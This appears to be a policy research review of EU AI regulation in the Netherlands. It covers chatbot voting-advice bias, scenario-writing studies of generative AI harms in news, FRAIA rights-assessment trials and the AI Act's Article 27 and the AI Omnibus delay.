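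Their main evidence against the practice is a test by the Dutch Data Protection Authority. As Euronews (2025) reported, the authority compared chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established voting aids that match people to parties through 30 questions. The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. Some parties, such as the Christian democratic CDA, hardly ever came first, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

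De León and colleagues added that people often consult voting aids in the last days of a campaign, when they have little time to check an answer. They recommended the established tools, journalism and the parties' own manifestos instead. The test is good evidence that chatbots gave poor advice in autumn 2025, but it did not measure how many voters followed that advice, and later models may behave differently. AlgoSoc could repeat the question fairly easily, because it also uses the LISS panel for its opinion monitor, which surveyed around 4,000 people in each of five waves between March 2024 and May 2026.

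### Stories as a way to find risks

It was easy to foresee that voters would consult chatbots, but other uses are harder to anticipate. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)*, propose looking for possible harms by asking many different people to write short stories about the future. Regulators and companies could use this method for the kind of systemic-risk monitoring that Helberger and Diakopoulos called for in 2023.

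Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger had criticized existing assessments two years earlier in *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* (2024). They objected that the AI Act and the DSA require companies to identify only "known" and "reasonably foreseeable" risks, so assessors rely on established measures and miss harms that nobody has recorded yet. The laws also leave much of the assessment to the companies, which may concentrate on the risks least disruptive to their business. Experts can also miss harms outside their experience.

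The complaint about foreseeability goes a little too far as a reading of the law. No legislator can oblige a company to find a risk that nobody could foresee, and "foreseeable" already covers harms that have not happened. But practice can be narrower than the law. The European Board for Digital Services brings together the national authorities that supervise the DSA. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the Board's first report on systemic risks, points out that the report covered only risks that had already materialised. SSE is most useful here because it widens the group of people whose foresight is taken into account.

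A study using SSE proceeds as follows:

1. The researchers recruit people with different connections to the technology, such as developers, professional users, ordinary users and members of marginalised groups.
2. They explain what the technology can do, where it fails and how it is developing, and they describe what makes a good story.
3. Each participant writes a story about how the technology affects people in the future.
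4. Participants reflect on their story. They may suggest how to prevent the harm, or consider whether a proposed law would have changed the outcome.
5. The researchers code the stories, which means that they mark each passage describing a harm, give it a short label and group related labels into themes. They can then count the themes and compare groups of participants.

SSE starts from a technology and the many things people might do with it, whereas FRAIA is a Dutch tool that organisations use to assess how one particular algorithm affects fundamental rights. SSE also suits systems without a fixed purpose. In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) used scenarios to study personal chatbots because a conventional assessment has little to assess when the purpose depends on each user.

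The researchers also address several objections in the 2024 proposal. One is that stories do not yield the standard metrics that companies and standards bodies prefer. They concede this and present SSE as a supplement to existing assessments. They expect that companies will not adopt it widely unless policymakers require it. Another objection is that SSE is expensive, because it involves paying participants and spending a long time reading. The researchers reply that protecting people from harm need not be cheap.

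Bias is harder to deal with. Participants tend to write about whatever the instructions draw their attention to, and some marginalised groups may be unable or unwilling to take part. The researchers recommend careful instructions and a culturally diverse team, which reduce the problem but do not remove it.

### What 119 stories said about AI in the news

In the summer of 2023, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger collected 156 stories from residents of EU countries for *Anticipating impacts* (2024), the largest application to news. They recruited the writers through Prolific, a website for paid studies. A third were news consumers, a third were content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and a third worked in information technology. Each received £11, and the best tenth of the stories earned a £2 bonus. Participants could write in their own language, and each story had to be at least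 1,000 characters long.

Participants in a study of this kind can let a chatbot do the writing, so the researchers blocked pasting into the text box. They then checked every story for four warning signs: a high score from an AI detector, a writing time under 20 minutes, less than two minutes spent on the instructions, and a structure typical of ChatGPT. They removed 17 stories with at least two of these signs and 20 that were off topic, which left 119.

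Two of the researchers independently coded 30 stories and agreed on a common scheme, and one of them coded the rest. They arrived at ten themes: well-being, labour, autonomy, legal rights, media quality, security, trustworthiness, politics, social cohesion and education. Nearly every story described a decline in media quality. Job losses and misinformation were also very common.

In one story, a content creator called Marcos refuses to use AI and tries to keep working as before, until clients stop calling. In another writer's story, a journalist has to choose between an unreliable AI tool and doing slower research himself. Kieslich and colleagues consider that such economic pressures and moral dilemmas add to expert-led frameworks, which had focused on consumers and society at large. The pressure on Marcos comes from competitors who use AI, so assessing only the faults in a model's output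 would miss it.

The groups also had different concerns. News consumers wrote more about well-being and whether they could still trust the news, while content creators described the loss of quality in the most detail. These differences support recruiting a mixed group. But no participant mentioned the environmental harms of AI, which experts regularly list. The instructions had pointed people towards the media, and most participants were white and well educated, so the ten themes are incomplete.

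Scenarios can show that a harm is conceivable and how it could plausibly come about, but not how likely it is. The method's *Guidebook on Scenario-Based Sociotechnical Envisioning* describes the aim as imagining possible outcomes rather than predicting accurately. The number of stories about a harm does not show its likelihood either, because people write about what they have heard of. Many participants wrote about fake news and job losses, which were both prominent in public debate in 2023.

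### Would Article 50 change the story?

After finishing their stories, participants considered whether a duty to disclose AI use would change them. The question was based on Article 52 of the draft Act, which became Article 50. Kieslich and colleagues sorted the answers into seven categories, of which these were the main ones:

| Group | Highly effective | Partly effective | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|
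| Content creators | 13 (34%) | 7 (18%) | 11 (29%) |
| Technology developers | 17 (44%) | 7 (18%) | 7 (18%) |
| News consumers | 13 (39%) | 9 (27%) | 5 (15%) |

Supporters mostly thought labels would help people recognise fake news. Sceptics said that malicious actors would ignore the duty to label and that readers would get used to labels, as smokers do to cigarette warnings. Content creators were the most doubtful group, but each group had only about 40 people, so the differences may be due to chance.

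In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos tried a cheaper way to study the same question. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write stories about the harms identified in the news study, set in the United States in 2029, and then rewrite each story as if Article 50 were in force. The researchers checked the 150 pairs and discarded 33, and 234 people rated stories from the remaining 117. They judged how severe and how plausible each harm was, how widely it would spread and how far it would affect vulnerable groups in particular.

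Participants saw Article 50 as helpful against harms to labour and well-being, but largely ineffective against harms to social cohesion and security. The second result fits the sceptics' point about malicious actors. The first is more surprising, because it is unclear how a label would bring back Marcos's clients. GPT-4 wrote both versions of the scenarios and was told that the second should include the law. If it wrote that version as though labelling would work, the ratings would reflect this. Barnett and colleagues therefore recommend the method as a first step before more expensive tests, such as experiments or pilot schemes.

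Their preparatory work also suggests that GPT-4 could not replace the human writers. When the researchers gave it only the general theme of well-being, it wrote about mental harm nine times out of ten and never about physical harm. It covered the full range only after they supplied the 50 specific harms from people's stories.

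## Applying the law: trials of rights assessments and studies of enforcement

From December 2027, Article 27 of the AI Act will require certain deployers to work out, before they use a high-risk system, whom it could harm. Dutch public bodies have been making similar assessments since 2021 with FRAIA, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment. Their experience gives some idea of how the duty will work.

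### Whom Article 27 covers

The duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) depends on both what an AI system does and who uses it. A city that ranks job applicants with recruitment software must do a FRIA because it is a public body. A supermarket chain that uses the same software does not have to, because Article 27 covers few private companies, even though its applicants face the same risks.

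Helberger reads this as leaving out most media companies and platforms. A commercial newspaper is not a public body, and recommending news is not one of the high-risk uses in Annex III. The largest platforms must still assess systemic risks under the DSA, but a newspaper or a small platform has neither duty.

Article 27 requires the deployer to describe the possible harms and how it would respond to them, but not to say whether the benefits justify the harm or whether a simpler method would do. FRAIA includes both of these questions. Under Article 27 alone, a deployer could answer everything honestly and then use a system that does more harm than good, unless another law forbids it. FRAIA also covers algorithms that are not AI, such as a fixed set of rules for selecting benefit claims to check.

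### FRAIA and the parking scan car

Researchers at Utrecht University developed FRAIA, a long questionnaire, for the Dutch Interior Ministry. The team that discusses it usually includes a lawyer, the project leader, technical staff and someone who knows the field. The English version, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), has four parts. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the team looks for safeguards or alternatives and then goes through the questions again.

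Van den Berg and van Berkel (2025), in *Algoritmes in actie*, a booklet from Utrecht's Data School, describe a car that several municipalities use to check parked vehicles. One municipality carried out a FRAIA on the car.

Part 1 covers why the organisation wants an algorithm. The municipalities wanted faster and more accurate checks for drivers who had not paid for parking. At this stage a team ranks its objectives, explains why a non-digital method would not be enough, and names the public values that the algorithm could harm.

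Part 2 is about the data and the algorithm. The car's 360-degree camera records number plates, and software checks whether each vehicle has the right to park there. If it does, the software deletes the data. The camera also films whatever else is in the street, so the municipality has to decide whether it may use those images for other purposes. Part 2 also covers the algorithm's accuracy. One woman kept receiving fines from a city she had never visited, because the scan cars mistook a dented plate on another vehicle for hers.

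Part 3 covers how people will use the output and what they need to use it properly. When the software finds no right to park, an employee reviews the case before issuing a fine. But the car cannot recognise a disabled parking card behind the windscreen, and cardholders regularly receive fines they do not owe.

In Part 4, the team identifies the fundamental rights that the algorithm affects, judges how serious the interference is, and decides whether the aims justify it. The scan car affects privacy and equal treatment. To protect privacy, the municipality carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and ensured that it could not link scanned plates to a person. Equal treatment was harder to protect because, although the car gives all drivers the same chance of a check, it puts disabled drivers at a disadvantage. A digital card linked to a number plate was supposed to help, but holders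 must register it again in every municipality they visit. A disabled child with several carers needs somebody to move the card between cars during the day. Van den Berg and van Berkel accept that such problems can continue after a FRAIA.

Article 27 might not require an assessment here at all, since parking checks do not obviously match any use in Annex III.

### Fifteen trials

In 2023, the Interior Ministry asked the Data School and Rijks ICT Gilde, a group of government technology specialists, to guide organisations through FRAIA. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 trials, which took place between autumn 2023 and spring 2024 according to a later evaluation. Eight were in municipalities, including two in The Hague. Other participants included the tax administration, the military police, the Education Inspectorate and two provinces. The researchers anonymised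 the feedback, so readers cannot follow a single algorithm through its trial.

The standard format was five hours, usually spread over three days, plus half an hour each for an intake interview and an evaluation. Between three and twenty people attended a session, and the researchers recommend four to eight. Some teams finished early and others ran out of time. According to the intake form used by Rijks ICT Gilde, the trial would not include a full, in-depth FRAIA, so five hours is better understood as the time needed for an introduction than for assessing a difficult system.

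Sceptical participants were "always positively surprised afterwards", largely because they learned how colleagues in other roles thought about the algorithm. But participants found the process slow and some questions irrelevant or unclear, and they often could not tell when an answer was good enough. The vast majority of organisations considered it redundant to do both a FRAIA and a DPIA because the questions overlap so much. Several external developers said they would have to charge their clients for the extra time. FRAIA is 95 pages long, although in *FRAIA in Action* (2024), a Government of the Netherlands interview about the trials, Straatman says about three quarters of those pages are explanation.

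Teams drew up further actions, and some found ethical problems serious enough to take back to the people responsible, even where the algorithm affected no fundamental right. But Straatman and colleagues do not report how many algorithms the organisations altered or abandoned as a result. Nearly all had brought an algorithm they had already developed or were already using, which leaves less room for change. Straatman adds in the interview that FRAIA often remains a one-off exercise. Rotterdam does better because it first checks whether each algorithm needs a FRAIA, and a named person signs off on the results and is accountable for them.

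The enthusiasm should be treated with some caution. Muis is one of FRAIA's original authors, and the facilitators evaluated their own sessions. The Data School's *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA)* explains that the school also offers training in the method. All the organisations volunteered, and the organisers had trouble finding enough of them. Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers were already motivated and unlikely to submit a very controversial algorithm. The complaints are more convincing because they come from people who wanted to take part.

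The main recommendations follow from those complaints:

- Use a quick scan to decide whether an algorithm needs a FRAIA.
- Appoint a chair who has no stake in the project, perhaps from a pool shared across government.
- Integrate FRAIA with the DPIA.
- Find out whether municipalities with the same algorithm can reuse each other's work. Article 27 already lets deployers rely on earlier assessments in similar cases.

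Muis, Straatman and Kamphorst (2025), in *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector*, draw advice for practitioners from the same 15 trials and call for an informal community where practitioners can share experience. Utrecht University's *New publication on Responsible AI by Data School* (2025) told organisations to "stop waiting for Brussels". That was good advice, because legislators have since postponed the legal duty.

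These trials are only loosely connected to AlgoSoc. The Interior Ministry paid for them, and three Data School staff members wrote the 2025 article. AlgoSoc accepted related work by the group for its April 2025 conference, and Utrecht University belongs to the consortium, but neither fact makes the three writers members of AlgoSoc.

### The quality of completed assessments

Utrecht's facilitators did not normally have access to the completed documents, so they could not judge the answers. For the ministry, Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, examined the answers to 570 questions in ten completed FRAIAs. They checked whether each answer addressed the question and whether each document was consistent, but they could not check whether the answers were true.

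In four of the ten rights assessments, most answers were complete and reasoned. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. All six privacy assessments (DPIAs) that the organisations supplied were reasonable to excellent. The organisations may have had more practice with DPIAs, which the GDPR has required for years, or the privacy questions may be easier to answer. If practice explains the difference, rights assessments could improve once they are compulsory.

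Blijden and colleagues also found that organisations too often wrote from their own point of view instead of the affected people's. This would be a serious weakness in a FRIA. Writing scenarios with members of the affected groups might help. The ministry had invited dozens of organisations and only five supplied documents, so the typical FRAIA may be worse than these ten.

An organisation can complete the form badly and still have a useful discussion. Blijden and colleagues report that every organisation started an ethical conversation, which had rarely happened before FRAIA. But under Article 27 the deployer must notify the supervisor of the assessment's results, and the supervisor will not have seen the discussion behind them. Straatman and colleagues had already warned that FRAIA is meant to help people deliberate and is not enough to prove compliance. A legal duty could turn it into the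 box-ticking exercise they wanted to avoid.

Blijden and colleagues recommend a shorter FRAIA that focuses on Part 4, with more guidance on specific topics such as bias and fraud detection. They evaluated the 2021 version; the second version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026, too late for them to consider.

### Kutscher's map of regulatory power

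A FRIA achieves little, even if it is good, when the authority that receives it lacks the staff to read it. *The EU AI Act* (Kutscher, 2025) examines who will have the resources to influence how the Act works. AlgoSoc describes Kutscher, a PhD researcher at Tilburg University, as a member, and the article acknowledges the consortium's funding.

Kutscher uses the idea of a "regulatory space", which Leigh Hancher and Michael Moran devised in the 1980s. A new law enters an area where public bodies, companies and other groups already have influence. Some of that influence comes from legal competencies, such as the power to investigate or impose fines. The rest comes from extra-legal capacities, such as expertise, staff and money. Kutscher went through the Act to identify the actors involved in regulating high-risk systems, and left out general-purpose models. These are the most important ones:

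| Actor | Legal competencies | Extra-legal capacities |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, with its AI Office | Issues guidelines, requests standards, amends annexes, selects expert advisers | A specialised office of its own |
| CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies | Write the standards that companies can follow to comply | Technical expertise, much of it from industry |
| Large AI companies | Classify their own systems and often assess them | Technical knowledge, money, lobbying |
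| Market surveillance authorities | Investigate, obtain documents and source code, order withdrawals | Staff and budgets that may vary by country |
| Fundamental rights bodies | Obtain documents that companies must keep under the Act | Legitimacy, but little money or technical expertise |

The standards bodies matter because the law presumes that a company following a harmonised standard meets the corresponding requirement. The standards are voluntary, but following them is the safest way to comply, so Kutscher calls CEN and CENELEC "quasi-rule-makers". Large companies can afford to send experts to the committees, while consumer groups may struggle to pay even for the finished standards. Like Helberger, Kutscher doubts that these bodies are equipped to deal with fundamental rights.

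Kutscher therefore expects companies to keep much of the power they had before the Act, and fears "a large setback for the guarantee of fundamental rights". Rights bodies must inform the market surveillance authorities when they request documents, and could gain influence by working with these authorities. Kutscher also wants governments to help civil society groups become notified bodies, the organisations authorised to assess high-risk systems. This would have limited effect, because most providers of Annex III systems outside biometrics assess their own compliance.

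Events in 2026 partly tested Kutscher's arguments. The standards bodies' lateness helped to delay the Annex III duties, so the law depended on them even more than Kutscher had suggested. However, Parliament and Council limited that dependence by fixing the new starting date. The delay does not prove that companies have used their expertise to weaken the standards' content. The delays in setting up national authorities fit Kutscher's concern that national resources would be as uneven as under the GDPR.

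### The case for enforcing the rules

In October 2025, a month before the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, technology companies were asking the EU to delay the Act. Helberger, van Dijck and de Vreese (2025) argued in *Europe wrote the AI rulebook. Can it deliver on its ambitions?* that Europe should apply its rules first and improve them through experience. They welcomed simpler bureaucracy but rejected any weakening of protection for citizens and deployers.

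The Commission wanted hospitals, farms and media companies to use more European AI. Helberger and her co-authors replied in part that good regulation would encourage this, because deployers would spend less time looking for reliable products, investors would face less legal risk, and consumers would worry less. They offered no data for these claims. The claim about deployers also fits poorly with Helberger's 2024 point that a newsroom can learn little about most general-purpose models from their compliance. It is more plausible for high-risk systems, whose providers have heavier duties.

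Their political argument is for "democratic digital sovereignty", which they describe as Europe's "ability to determine the rules, values and vision for the future" of its society. They want open protocols, interoperable systems, citizens who can contest decisions, institutions that can decide not to use AI, and governments that depend less on the technologies they regulate. In their view, storing data in Europe does not achieve this sovereignty, and neither does replacing an American cloud giant with a European one, which could just as easily put profit above public values. They accept that their proposals may cost more in the short term but do not estimate how much.

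### Simplification and the AI Omnibus

The FRAIA trials provide some of the best evidence for simplification, because organisations that valued the assessment still complained about doing much of it twice. The Omnibus addresses this by letting deployers reuse parts of their DPIA in a FRIA. That seems to meet the essay's test of reducing bureaucracy without reducing protection, provided deployers do not copy too much. According to FRAIA's instructions, a DPIA is narrower because it is mainly about personal data. A DPIA on the scan car could cover drivers' privacy and still miss the unfair fines for disabled people.

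The postponement is harder to judge by the same test. There were good reasons for it, since standards were missing, authorities were late, and companies would have had to guess how to meet detailed requirements. But applicants ranked by software in the meantime go without the new protections, and the exemption for existing systems extends that gap. The high-risk duties as written may be almost as strict as before, but fewer people will benefit from them for several years.

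Clancy (2026) reported in June, in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, that banks were pleased with the delay. They have an interest in it because credit scoring is a high-risk use that also requires a FRIA. From August, they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and was disappointed that the Omnibus changes were "more cosmetic than real", mainly giving Brussels more time. The consumer organisation BEUC was disappointed for the opposite reason, having objected to the delay. Raposo's description of the postponement is fair, but the Omnibus also simplified duties for smaller organisations and tightened the rules on intimate deepfakes, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* points out.

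Organisations will benefit from the extra time only if they use it to prepare. The Dutch government's news site Digital Government reported in July 2026 that organisations could start using a new technical agreement on bias and discrimination in profiling algorithms. The agreement may help with some of the questions that were answered in keywords in the weaker FRAIAs.
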